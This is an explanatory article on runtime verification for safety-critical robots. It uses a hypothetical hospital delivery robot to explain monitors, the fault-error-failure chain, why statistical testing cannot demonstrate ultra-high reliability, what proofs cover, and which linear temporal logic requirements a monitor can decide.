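# Runtime verification and monitoring-oriented programming for safety-critical robots and AI

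## Software faults, specifications and the idea of checking a system while it runs

Runtime verification means checking a system against a precise statement of how it should behave, either while the system runs or from a recording of a run. Engineers apply it to software, hardware and machines that combine the two, such as robots. It matters most for safety-critical systems, whose failure can cause death, injury or serious damage.

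### A robot, a requirement and a monitor

In a hypothetical example, a robot delivers medicines along hospital corridors. It has a laser scanner at the front, a computer that steers, and a pair of motors. One requirement is that when the scanner reports a person within one metre, the computer must send the motors a stop command within 0.3 seconds, and must not send another drive command until the scanner reports that the way is clear.

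That requirement is close to a specification, a precise statement of the behaviour that a system must or must not show, but everyday English leaves gaps. "Stop" here means a command to the motors, so a robot that sent the command on time and then slid along a wet floor would have met the requirement. *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, by Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, calls such ambiguity a common issue in writing specifications. This is one reason the field prefers formal languages, in which a statement has exactly one meaning.

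An event is one observed step of the running system. Four kinds are enough for this robot: *person near*, *way clear*, *drive* and *stop*, each recorded with its time. The events of one run so far, in order, form a trace. For example, a trace might be *drive* at 10.0 seconds, *person near* at 10.4, *stop* at 10.6, *way clear* at 14.2 and *drive* at 14.3.

A monitor is a program or device that reads the trace and gives one of three verdicts: satisfied, violated or not yet decided. The verdict for the trace above is "not yet decided", even though the robot did everything right, because somebody else may step out of a doorway at 15 seconds. If no *stop* had arrived by 10.7 seconds, the verdict would have been "violated", and nothing the robot did later could have changed it. Other requirements can be permanently satisfied. For example, if the robot must test its brakes before it first moves,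 the verdict becomes "satisfied" once it has done so. Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, argue that a monitor limited to yes and no would mislead, since a "yes" would hide the possibility that the next event breaks the rule.

The monitor receives events through instrumentation, which is the code or hardware added to make them visible. The design of the instrumentation determines what the monitor can check, and it is easy to get wrong. Bartocci and colleagues give the example of a rule that a traffic light's green must be followed by red. If the instrumentation also records presses of the pedestrian button, a press between green and red breaks the rule as literally written, even though the light worked correctly. They also distinguish the name of an event from what it stands for. *Person near* means that the scanner's software has reported a person,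 and the monitor cannot independently check whether a person is there.

People will rely on the monitor's verdict, so the monitor has to be more trustworthy than the system it checks. Engineers therefore usually generate monitors from the specification instead of writing them by hand, which removes one source of mistakes and makes it easier to prove properties of the monitor.

### Faults, errors and failures

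The words "fault", "error" and "failure" are nearly interchangeable in ordinary speech, but *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines them as separate steps in a causal chain. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the known or presumed cause of an error.

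Suppose the programmer of the hospital robot's scanner software left room for only one person's distance, so a second person in view overwrites the distance to the first. This mistake is a fault, and it can lie dormant for months while the robot meets people one at a time. When a nurse stands 0.8 metres away and a visitor three metres away, the stored distance to the nearest person becomes three metres, and the robot's state now contains an error. If the robot is parked at its charger, the error has no effect. If it is moving, it drives into the nurse, which is a failure. A part's failure is also a fault in the larger system, so the scanner's failure to report the nurse is a fault in the robot as a whole.

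In the same example, what a monitor can detect depends on the instrumentation. A monitor that reads only the scanner software's processed reports receives no *person near* event, so it raises no alarm while the robot hits the nurse. If the trace also included the raw laser readings, and the specification related them to the stored distance, a monitor could report the error before it became a failure.

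Leucker and Schallhart follow a different convention for these terms, in which an "error" is the human mistake and a "fault" is the resulting deviation in the system's state. The underlying chain is much the same, but readers have to translate the terms between the two literatures.

### Reliable and still unsafe

As Avižienis and colleagues define failure, a system can also fail while meeting its specification, if the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. A system can therefore be reliable, in the sense that it meets its specification, and still be unsafe.

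Quality is the broadest of these terms and covers whatever makes a product good for its buyers and users, including speed, price and ease of use. Reliability is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over a given time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, which are unplanned and unacceptable losses. The last two definitions come from Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), a book on accident prevention that describes confusing reliability with safety as one of the most pervasive mistakes in engineering.

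Its main example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999. Sensors in the landing legs were meant to detect touchdown and trigger the shutdown of the descent engines. When the legs unfolded during the descent, the sensors produced spurious signals, an expected kind of noise. The onboard software switched the engines off because its engineers had been told that such signals meant touchdown. According to Spaceflight Now, the craft was still about 130 feet (40 metres) up and hit the ground at roughly 50 miles an hour. The legs and the software each met their requirements, but the designers had not accounted for how the two would interact.

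A review board found compelling evidence for this explanation, but according to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, no flight data corroborate it, and the board could not rule out other causes. The point about reliability still holds, because a design with this flaw would have been unsafe even if something else destroyed the lander.

The case shows that runtime verification depends on the quality of the specification. A monitor that checked the lander's software against the requirement "shut down the engines when the legs signal touchdown" would have found no violation. A monitor could have detected the fault by checking a requirement on the whole spacecraft, such as that the engines must not stop while the measured altitude is above a few metres, but only if someone had thought to write that requirement and the monitor could observe the altitude.

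An unreliable machine can still be safe. A hospital delivery robot that halted at every shadow would do its job poorly but would be harmless, at least in the corridor. Safety requirements can also conflict. Leveson describes automated train doors that must not open unless the train has stopped in line with a platform, but must also open anywhere in an emergency. Whoever writes the specification has to decide which rule takes priority and when, because a monitor that checked both rules as stated would report a violation during every evacuation between stations.

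### Testing, static verification and runtime verification

Engineers have three broad ways of finding out whether a system keeps its specification.

Testing runs the system on chosen inputs and compares what it does with what it should do. For the hospital robot, a team might stage several hundred encounters with people stepping out of doorways. Each success shows that the robot behaved correctly in that case, but strictly proves nothing about cases the team did not stage. Statistical methods can estimate how much confidence a long series of successes justifies, but they have severe limits for dangerous machines. Testing is weakest against the faults most likely to remain in a finished product. Avižienis and colleagues observe that most development faults left in large and complex software are "elusive", meaning that they become active only under rare, intricate combinations of internal state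 and outside requests that are hard to reproduce. The overwritten distance to the nurse is a mild example.

Static verification reasons about a program, or a mathematical model of it, without running it. In theorem proving, people construct a proof that the program is correct, mostly by hand. In model checking, a tool automatically explores every state that a finite model can reach. Either method can establish whether a requirement holds in every run of the model, including runs that nobody imagined. But the number of states grows very quickly with the size of the system. Thirty independent on/off variables already allow more than a billion combinations, and a robot's software has far more than thirty variables. Goodloe, Scott and Perez (2024), researchers working with NASA, say in their presentation *An Assured Open-Source Framework for Runtime Verification* that most software is too large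 for formal verification and that the work requires a very specialised workforce.

Leucker points out that a program verified in advance may still behave differently from its model when it runs, if the compiler (the tool that translates source code into machine instructions) has a bug or the surroundings differ from what the engineers assumed. For example, a proof that the hospital robot always stops in time may depend on the scanner delivering its readings within a set limit. If a replacement scanner is too slow to meet that limit, the proof no longer applies to the robot.

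Runtime verification checks a system's current run against a specification. This is computationally much easier than model checking, because a monitor only has to decide whether one trace satisfies the specification, while a model checker has to show that every possible trace does. Runtime verification also needs no model. Leucker and Schallhart therefore recommend it where part of the system is a closed box, such as a purchased library without source code, or where nobody can describe the environment well enough in advance to test for it. They also recommend it as a double check on safety-critical requirements that engineers have already tested or proved.

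Runtime verification gives up coverage. Sánchez and Schneider (2019) describe this as trading completeness for applicability, because nobody observes all the traces and the monitor typically processes only the beginning of a run that could go on indefinitely. A month without an alarm therefore doesn't establish whether the system will meet its specification the next month.

Runtime verification overlaps with testing. Developers can attach a monitor to a system in the laboratory and use it to check test runs, and Katsaros and Nenzi (2023), in *Runtime Verification*, list testing and debugging before release among the field's standard uses. If the monitor stays in the finished product, the result is what Leucker and Schallhart call "testing forever", which they consider complete "in a certain sense". It is complete only in that every run that occurs is checked. Those checks happen while the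 robot is already working among patients, when a violation may injure someone.

### During the run or afterwards

A monitor can work offline or online. In offline monitoring, the system writes its events to a file and the monitor reads the file after the run. The hospital could check each night's log the next morning. Speed hardly matters, and the monitor can read the whole trace, backwards if that helps. However, a violation at ten in the evening isn't found until eight the next day, which is too late to help the nurse, although the finding is still useful for repairing the fault.

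In online monitoring, the monitor runs alongside the system. It has only the trace so far, must update its verdict after each event, and must not use so much computing time that it disturbs the system. Online monitoring can be synchronous or asynchronous. In synchronous monitoring, the system waits after each event until the monitor has processed it. This slows the system but detects a violation before the next step. In asynchronous monitoring, the system continues without waiting, and the monitor may run some way behind.

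*A Retrospective Look at the Monitoring and Checking (MaC) Framework*, by Kannan, Kim and colleagues, describes a subtler problem with deadlines. A monitor that gets the time only from the timestamps on incoming events cannot detect a missed deadline until a later event arrives. If the hospital robot's computer freezes just after *person near*, with the motors still turning, neither *stop* nor any other event arrives, and the monitor waits indefinitely. It therefore needs its own clock, and its designers then have to consider whether that clock agrees with the robot's and how long messages take to arrive.

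Definitions of runtime verification differ on whether a monitor should also act on what it finds. Leucker and Schallhart limit runtime verification to detecting violations, while Goodloe and colleagues also include the procedures that steer the system into a safe state afterwards. It is clearer to use "runtime verification" for the checking and "runtime enforcement" for changing, blocking or replacing the system's actions so that it meets the specification.

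### Where the field came from

People monitored running machines long before anyone called it verification, but they had no formal theory of it. Goodloe and colleagues trace the roots of runtime verification to the monitoring of system logs in the 1970s and to the Simplex architecture of the 1990s, in which a simple, trusted controller can take over from a more capable one.

The Monitoring and Checking (MaC) project, which the US Office of Naval Research funded from 1997 to 2002, set out to develop the formal framework that runtime monitoring lacked. Kannan and colleagues explain that proving safety and security properties of programs in advance was difficult, while monitoring looked feasible. The project started from program checking, a technique for programs that compute an answer and then stop. It works because checking an answer often takes less computation than producing it. But a robot's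 controller never delivers a final answer, and its correct behaviour has no standard definition. The project therefore took its notion of correctness from model checking, where specifications state the order in which events may occur.

The group then had to connect such abstract events with the details of a particular program. It left this to the programmer, who knew which variables and function calls mattered, and provided one language for defining events and another for stating requirements. If *stop* changes from one function call to another, the programmer revises only the definition of the event, and the requirement stays the same. Two decades later the team still regarded this separation as one of its most important insights. Java-MaC, the version for Java programs, appeared in 2001. Its monitor ran asynchronously to avoid slowing the program down. The team later considered this decision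 "not completely justified", because collecting and sending the events often added more overhead than checking them on the spot.

A second line of work developed at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, where researchers were trying to verify the software of autonomous spacecraft and rovers. In a June 2000 tutorial, Havelund, Pecheur and colleagues (2000) taught model checking and the "runtime analysis of programs" together. The following year, Klaus Havelund and Grigore Roşu of the Ames group started a workshop called Runtime Verification, where the MaC team presented Java-MaC. The workshop became a conference in 2010. Monitoring-oriented programming, in which the monitors and the code they trigger become part of the program itself, came from the same community of researchers. In 2023, both keynote talks at the conference dealt with autonomous systems that contain machine-learned components.

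The original motive for runtime verification was to check at run time whatever was too hard to prove. In their retrospective, Kannan and colleagues judge this insufficient for safety-critical systems, since discovering a violation in the middle of a mission may leave no time to react. The hospital robot, moving at 0.8 metres a second, covers one metre in 1.25 seconds. If a monitor reports a missed deadline after 0.3 seconds, 0.95 seconds remain for something else to stop the wheels within that metre. That may be enough for an automatic brake, but not for a person at a control desk. Had the requirement allowed the computer 1.2 seconds, only 0.05 seconds would remain, which is hardly enough even for an automatic brake.

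## How much assurance testing and proof can give before release

A monitor that reports a violation 0.05 seconds before a collision is of little use, so engineers would rather know before release that the violation will not happen. For modest failure rates, testing can give them good grounds for believing this. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) and Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) argue, mostly by arithmetic, that testing cannot do so for the lower rates that aviation and some other industries demand.

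### The argument against testing

The most commonly quoted target for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, Littlewood and Strigini point out, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

The next premise is that software has a failure rate, even though it doesn't wear out. Butler and Finelli concede that, strictly speaking, a program either meets its specification or doesn't. But its inputs arrive from the outside world in an unpredictable order, so its failures are unpredictable even when the program contains no randomness. Suppose each input has the same small probability p of triggering a failure, and the program handles K inputs an hour. The chance of running for t hours without a failure is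 then (1 − p)^(Kt), which is very nearly e^(−λt), where λ = pK is the failure rate per hour.

Now suppose that testers treat the program as a closed box, run it for t hours under realistic conditions and see no failure. The usual convention is to rule out any rate that would have produced such a clean result less than 5% of the time. The borderline rate satisfies

e^(−λt) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/t = 2.996/t, or about 3/t.

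If a system runs for t hours without failing, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/t. Showing a bound of one failure per billion hours therefore takes three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would need 340 years. If one copy failed during the test, the required total would rise to about 4.7 billion hours. If the engineers then repaired the fault, they would, strictly speaking, have a new program with no test record.

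Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that the rate stays constant, test conditions match real use, and somebody notices every failure.

The 1993 papers examine two apparent ways round the problem. One is to use a "reliability growth model", which extrapolates the fall in a program's failure rate as engineers find and repair faults. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, in which the failure probability of one program fell from 0.98 per input after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. By the fitted trend, a program handling ten inputs a second would need 23 repairs to reach a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. Because frequent faults surface early, the remaining ones are rare, and the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

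Another approach is redundancy. If three teams write separate versions of a program and the system takes a majority vote, two versions have to fail on the same input before the system does. If failures were independent, two versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours would fail together only about once in ten billion hours. But experiments have contradicted the assumption of independence. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independence predicts. One explanation, cited by Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder to handle than others, so separate teams make mistakes on the same ones. For a very reliable system, a test of reasonable length can't show whether failures are independent. If the true rate of coincident failures were one in ten million hours, a hundred years of testing would most likely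 show none.

### The same sum for road deaths

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the US research institute RAND, using miles instead of hours. The US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance the cars would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years.

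Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% takes far more driving, 8.8 billion miles, because the cars would first have to be involved in about 96 deaths. An 80% chance of demonstrating a true 20% improvement on human drivers requires 11 billion miles, or about 500 years of driving for the same fleet. Reported injuries are more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate, and the fleet could drive that in two months.

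The result depends heavily on the choice of 100 cars. A contributor to a system-safety mailing list, in the thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, calculated that 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The calculation is correct, but a fleet that large would in practice consist of cars that customers already own, so the evidence would arrive after release.

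By June 2026, robotaxis run by Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver, according to the company's own figures for five urban areas. That is just short of RAND's 275 million. Those miles were not free of deaths by RAND's benchmark, which counts deaths regardless of fault. In September 2025, for example, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after another car hit him, according to the Arizona news report *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. With one death, the same statistical test requires about 435 million miles, and each further death increases that distance. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* notes that the company still has too few miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

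The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo's own comparison found 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, found 81% fewer per mile in a separate study of 50 million miles. Both results apply to the conditions in which the cars drove. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* points out that Waymo's comparison leaves out motorways and covers cities where it hardly ever snows.

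### Faster tests, prior evidence and weaker targets

One possible objection to the 1993 argument is that testing need not run in real time. Butler and Finelli agree, and work out when faster testing helps. Suppose a test takes 0.1 seconds per input and the target is again one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A system that receives ten inputs a second needs over a million years of testing, but one that receives a single input a day needs 1.3 years, because each day of its working life takes only a tenth of a second to test. Accelerated testing can therefore work for an emergency shutdown device that rarely has to act, but it does little for a flight controller or a robot that reads its scanner many times a second.

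Simulation makes more testing possible before release, since many computers can run at once. By 2020 Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles, against 20 million on real roads. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their paper after two decades in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and accepted that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible. Confidence in the results then depends on the simulator and on the "oracle", the procedure that decides whether each simulated run was correct. A billion simulated corridors cannot show how a robot handles glass doors if nobody modelled how glass reflects a laser. A monitor generated from the specification can serve as the oracle, but it will apply any mistake in the specification to every run.

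Another reply is that engineers rarely start from ignorance. They know how a system was designed, what they have verified and how similar systems have fared. Bayesian statistics can take this knowledge into account, because the assessor states a degree of belief before the test and then revises it using the results. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) asked how far this would reduce RAND's figure of 275 million miles. In their deliberately pessimistic method, the assessor states only a confidence that the cars have met some engineering goal, and the calculation makes the least favourable assumptions about everything else.

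Suppose the goal is a car a hundred times safer than a human driver, and the assessor is 90% confident that the developers have met it. In the worst case, the remaining 10% is the probability that the car is barely more dangerous than a human driver, which is the hardest kind of unsafe car to detect. To reach 95% confidence, the road test has to raise the odds from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1, a factor of 2.1, which takes 69 million miles without a death. An assessor who starts at 10% confidence has odds of 1 to 9, so the test has to raise them by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million death-free miles.

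The saving is real, but nearly all of the confidence in the first case existed before the cars went on the road. Littlewood and Strigini had already made this objection with their own example. An observer who concludes from a thousand hours without failure that a system will probably last a million hours must have believed beforehand that it had almost an even chance of doing so. A Bayesian argument is therefore only as good as the grounds for its prior. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these grounds could come from a simple safety subsystem without learned components, which engineers can verify by conventional means.

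Software updates weaken the argument further. Suppose version A of the car has driven its 69 million miles and the developers replace it with version B. If the assessor is 99% confident that B is no worse than A, B must drive about 19 million miles. At 80% confidence, it must drive about 170 million, more than A needed, because the strong prior belief applied only to A. A company that retrains its driving software every few weeks would face this calculation with each update.

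The third reply is that many systems don't need a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours. Under guidance for the British nuclear industry in 1993, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. By the 3/t rule, with demands in place of hours, demonstrating that rate takes about 30,000 test demands without a failure, or three weeks at one a minute. A hospital might decide that its delivery robots may cause at most one injury in 100,000 hours. Fifty robots running around the clock could accumulate the 300,000 injury-free hours needed in about eight months.

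Setting a weaker reliability target for software means relying on something else to catch its failures. In nuclear plants, this means separate protection systems, and multiplying their failure probabilities is again valid only if they fail independently. There has also been pressure for stricter targets. Littlewood and Strigini report that by 2011 the protection system of a proposed British reactor had to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a hundred times stricter than the figure for the Sizewell B plant twenty years earlier. They also reject the fixed limits that others have attributed to them. How much reliability anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and on the evidence its builders can collect.

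Engineers still disagree about what to do when the evidence falls short. Standards mostly prescribe good engineering practice. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* it also acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way. Some engineers take the 1993 argument as a justification for certifying software by its development process, without quantifying its reliability. Littlewood and Strigini draw nearly the opposite conclusion, that the people who accept the risk should be told when nobody can show that a system meets its target. Their reading seems better, because following a recommended process doesn't supply the missing evidence about failures.

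### What a proof covers

Proof avoids the need for statistics, because a program with no design faults has no failure rate to estimate. Only the physical failure of parts remains, and engineers know how to measure that. The strongest case for proof in robotics comes from work such as André Platzer's on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls something that moves. Platzer combines the control program and the equations of motion in one mathematical model and proves that the whole model stays safe.

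Suppose the hospital robot moves at 0.8 metres a second at most, sends the stop command within 0.3 seconds of the scanner's report, and then slows by at least 0.5 metres a second every second. It travels at most 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 metres before braking and 0.8²/(2 × 0.5) = 0.64 metres while braking. The total is 0.88 metres, so it stops short of a person standing one metre away. This calculation covers every lower speed, shorter delay and stronger brake, which no list of staged encounters could do. A full proof would also have to show that the program sends the command in time from every state it can reach. That is the laborious part, and Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that it is tractable only if engineers design the system with proof in mind.

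On a wet floor, the same robot might decelerate at only 0.3 metres per second squared. It would then need 1.31 metres to stop and would hit the person. The proof is still valid, but it assumed stronger braking. It also assumed that the person stands still. Even on the dry floor, the robot takes 1.9 seconds to stop, and someone walking towards it at one metre per second would have reached it by then.

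A proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. Littlewood and Strigini regard this as the fundamental limit of proof. Human error and faults in proof tools can also make a proof wrong, though better tools can reduce such mistakes. Bridge builders guard against a poor model by adding a margin of strength. Engineers can do the same with the physical part of a robot's model by assuming worse brakes and faster pedestrians and proving safety under those assumptions. This generally doesn't work for the software part, which has no single quantity, like load on a beam, that they could increase to be on the safe side. Engineers can also have a monitor check the model's assumptions while the machine runs, as in the ModelPlex method.

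In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often proved properties fail in practice. Without those figures, an assessor who wants to use a proof as prior evidence in a Bayesian calculation has little basis for choosing between 90% and 99% confidence.

### Which remaining faults a monitor would see

Some faults will therefore survive both testing and proof, and many of them will be rare. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Testing before release is unlikely to find such a fault, but if customers run 10,000 copies, it will appear about twice a year. A monitor in each copy can detect the violation when it happens, even if nobody predicted the cause, provided the monitor can recognise that kind of violation.

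Whether a monitor can detect a fault depends on how the fault shows itself. Wrong, late or missing outputs are the easiest case, since a monitor with its own clock can detect all three. The trace shows when a program skips a step or performs steps in the wrong order, if the instrumentation records those steps as events.

Corrupted internal data is harder to detect, because the program can keep producing plausible outputs, as the hospital robot's scanner software did with the overwritten distance. The monitor cannot detect a gap in the specification, such as the Mars Polar Lander's, no matter how many events the instrumentation records.

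## What a monitor can and cannot decide from what it has seen

Even with a sound specification and complete instrumentation, a monitor observes only the beginning of a run. This is enough to reach a verdict on some requirements, but others can't be decided from any beginning, however long. Engineers can determine which kind a requirement is before the system runs, but only if they state it in a formal language. In runtime verification, that language is most often linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977.

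### Requirements in linear temporal logic

LTL treats a run as an endless sequence of steps. At each step, basic statements such as *docked* or *moving* are either true or false. The usual connectives combine them: ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and → for "if … then". Four more operators refer to the order of steps:

- **Always**, written G: G p means that p is true now and at every later step. G (near → ¬fast) forbids the hospital's delivery robot to go fast while a person is near.
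- **Eventually**, written F: F p means that p is true now or at some later step. F docked requires the robot to reach its charger at some point.
- **Next**, written X: X p means that p is true at the following step. G (bump → X stopped) requires the robot to be at a standstill one step after it bumps into anything.
- **Until**, written U: p U q means that q is true now or at some later step, and that p is true at every step before that. ¬moving U tested keeps the robot still until it has tested its brakes.

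"Next" and "until" are enough to define the other two operators, F ("eventually") and G ("always"). F p is short for true U p, and G p is short for ¬F ¬p, since p always holds if ¬p never does.

In LTL, p U q ("p until q") requires q to happen eventually. The everyday English "until" is less definite. For example, "Don't move until you have tested the brakes" doesn't clearly require a brake test. Some versions of the logic add a "weak until", which also allows p to hold forever without q.

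### Verdicts on an unfinished run

An LTL formula is true or false of an endless run, and a monitor has only a finite trace. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, bridged the gap by considering everything that could happen next. For a finite trace u and a formula φ, the verdict is

- satisfied, if every infinite continuation of u gives a run that satisfies φ;
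- violated, if no infinite continuation of u does;
- undecided, if some continuations do and others don't.

The continuations include every conceivable sequence of steps, even ones the robot could not physically produce, because the monitor has no model of the robot. Under this definition, the monitor must report a violation at the first step after which no continuation can satisfy the property, and that verdict is permanent.

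In *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) stress that "undecided" is the absence of a truth value, not a third one. Before the first step, both halves of F docked ∨ F ¬docked are undecided, but the whole formula is already satisfied because the robot must be either docked or not at step 1. If the second half is F ¬charging instead, both halves are still undecided, and so is the whole. No table of rules can therefore give the verdict on a formula from the verdicts on its parts. Amjad and colleagues instead track the sets of traces that settle each part, and they checked their proofs with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

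Splitting a specification among several monitors can hide a contradiction between its rules. Suppose one rule requires a delivery robot to visit the isolation ward eventually, and another forbids it from ever entering. A single monitor for both rules reports a violation before the robot has moved. Two separate monitors both start at "undecided", and neither reports a violation as long as the robot stays out of the ward.

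### No motion until the guard closes

A robot arm in the hospital's pharmacy packs medicines behind a hinged guard. The arm must not move until the guard is closed, written formally as ¬moving U closed.

Suppose that at steps 1 and 2 the arm is still and the guard is open. The verdict is undecided, because the guard might close at step 3 or the arm might move. If the guard closes at step 3, every continuation satisfies the formula, and the verdict becomes "satisfied". If the arm moves at step 3 with the guard still open, no continuation satisfies the formula, and the verdict becomes "violated". A finite trace is called a good prefix if every continuation satisfies the formula, and a bad prefix if none does. Bauer and colleagues work through a formula of the same form, which forbids a C++ program from starting new threads before it has finished initialising.

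The formula covers only the time before the guard first closes, so the verdict stays "satisfied" even if the guard swings open again at step 4 while the arm is moving. To protect people's hands throughout the run, the engineers would need G (moving → closed). A monitor can report that this formula is violated, but never that it is satisfied.

The monitor never reaches a verdict if the guard stays open and the arm stays still forever. This run violates the formula, because "until" requires the guard to close eventually, but the monitor can't report the violation because the guard might still close at the next step. Under "weak until", which doesn't require the guard to close, the same run would satisfy the formula. The monitor would be identical, though, because the two versions differ only on this infinite run, which can't be observed in full.

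### The lift that eventually comes

The delivery robot calls a lift to change floors. One requirement is that whenever the robot calls the lift, the lift eventually comes, written G (call → F come). This is a standard kind of requirement, in which every request must eventually get a response.

Suppose the robot calls the lift at step 1 and the lift comes at step 3. The monitor can't report "satisfied", because the robot may call again and wait for ever. Now suppose the robot calls again at step 7 and the lift hasn't come a thousand steps later. The monitor can't report "violated" either, because the lift may come at step 1,008 and the robot may never call it again. The same two arguments apply after any finite trace, so the monitor reports "undecided" at every step and is useless.

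Bauer and colleagues call a trace an ugly prefix if no continuation of it can produce a verdict. For the lift formula, every trace is ugly, even the empty one. A formula is monitorable, in the sense Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks introduced in 2006, if it has no ugly prefixes, which means that at every point in the run some continuation can still produce a verdict.

One response is to make the monitor's verdicts provisional. Bartocci and colleagues describe a scheme that adds two verdicts, "currently true" and "currently false", for a run that might stop at any moment. The lift formula would be currently false while a call is waiting and currently true otherwise. These verdicts are useful if the hospital switches the robot off at night with a call outstanding. But "currently false" is weak grounds for an emergency stop, because the lift's next arrival can reverse it.

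### The lift with a deadline

The more common remedy is a deadline. Suppose the lift has to come within five steps of each call. LTL can express this without a new operator, because "within five steps" is short for a list of alternatives:

F≤5 come = come ∨ X come ∨ X X come ∨ … ∨ X X X X X come

The requirement becomes G (call → F≤5 come). If the robot calls at step 7, the lift must come at some step from 7 to 12. If it comes at step 10, the verdict remains undecided and the monitor waits for the next call. If it has not come by step 12, the verdict is "violated", and no later arrival can change it.

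The monitor has to remember only how long the oldest unanswered call has been waiting. It needs seven states: one for "no call waiting", five for calls that have waited zero to four steps, and one for "violated". It doesn't need to count the calls, because the formula doesn't pair arrivals with calls. If the robot calls three times and the lift comes once, that arrival answers all three.

With the deadline, if the monitor has not reported a violation, the lift has answered every call that is at least five steps old. The monitor still can't report "satisfied", since the robot may always call again. The new formula also forbids runs that the old one allowed, such as one in which the lift eventually comes, but not until step 13. The violation verdict is permanent, so the engineers must restart the monitor to catch the next violation. They should therefore base the five-step limit on an actual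 hazard, such as how long the robot may block the corridor while it waits. A number of steps corresponds to a set amount of time only if the steps come at fixed intervals, but other logics handle clock time directly.

### Safety, co-safety and what lies between

The formula with the deadline is a safety property, which means that every endless run that breaks it has a bad prefix, so a monitor can catch every violation after finitely many steps. With a co-safety property, every endless run that satisfies it has a good prefix, so a monitor can confirm every success after finitely many steps. "Safety" is a technical term here. A safety property may have nothing to do with injury, and a requirement that prevents injuries need not be a safety property.

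The table shows how some typical formulas behave. The classification comes from Bauer and colleagues and from Bollig's lecture notes *Runtime Verification: Monitoring, Knowledge, and Uncertainty* (2026).

| Formula | Example | Possible final verdicts | Kind | Monitorable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G p | The robot always stays on its floor | violated | safety | yes |
| F p | The robot eventually docks | satisfied | co-safety | yes |
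| X p | The robot is docked at the next step | both | safety and co-safety | yes |
| p U q | The arm stays still until the guard closes | both | co-safety | yes |
| F p ∨ G q | The robot eventually docks, or its warning light stays on for ever | satisfied | neither | yes |
| G F p | The robot docks again and again, for ever | none | neither | no |
| X p ∨ G F p | The robot is docked at the next step, or docks again and again for ever | satisfied | neither | no |

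Bauer and colleagues use formulas such as F p ∨ G q to show that monitoring can work for properties other than safety properties, contrary to a popular belief. If a monitor for a safety property stayed silent for the whole of an endless run, the run would have satisfied the property. This inference fails for the warning light. A robot that never docks satisfies the requirement if it keeps its light on and violates it if it switches the light off, but the monitor reports "undecided" at every step in both cases.

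With the formula in the last row, a monitor can become useless during the run. If the robot is docked at the second step, the verdict is "satisfied". If it isn't, only the unmonitorable half of the formula remains, and no later event can settle it. A well-designed monitor would then report that it can be switched off, because operators need to respond differently to a verdict that is still pending than to one that can never be reached.

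Not everyone accepts Pnueli and Zaks's definition. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* gives the example of a requirement that failure never occur and success eventually come, or (G ¬failure) ∧ (F success). This is monitorable by Pnueli and Zaks's definition, because a failure could always still occur and would show that the requirement is violated. But a run in which neither failure nor success ever comes also violates the requirement, and no monitor can detect that. Some other definitions, including an early one by Kim and colleagues, exclude this formula because they require that a monitor be able to detect every violation. A stricter definition of this kind seems more useful for safety-critical systems, since an engineer who reads that a requirement is "monitorable" will probably assume that a monitor can detect every violation.

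### Building the monitor

Bauer and colleagues also showed how to generate a monitor automatically from any LTL formula, such as the guard formula ¬moving U closed.

1. Write down the formula and its negation.
2. Translate each into a Büchi automaton, a diagram of states and arrows that accepts an endless run if some path through the diagram matches the run and passes through a marked state infinitely often. Standard algorithms do this.
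3. For each state, check whether the automaton could accept any endless run at all if it started there. This is the emptiness check, and it takes time proportional to the automaton's size. States that pass are "live", and a finite trace that can lead to a live state can still become an accepted run.
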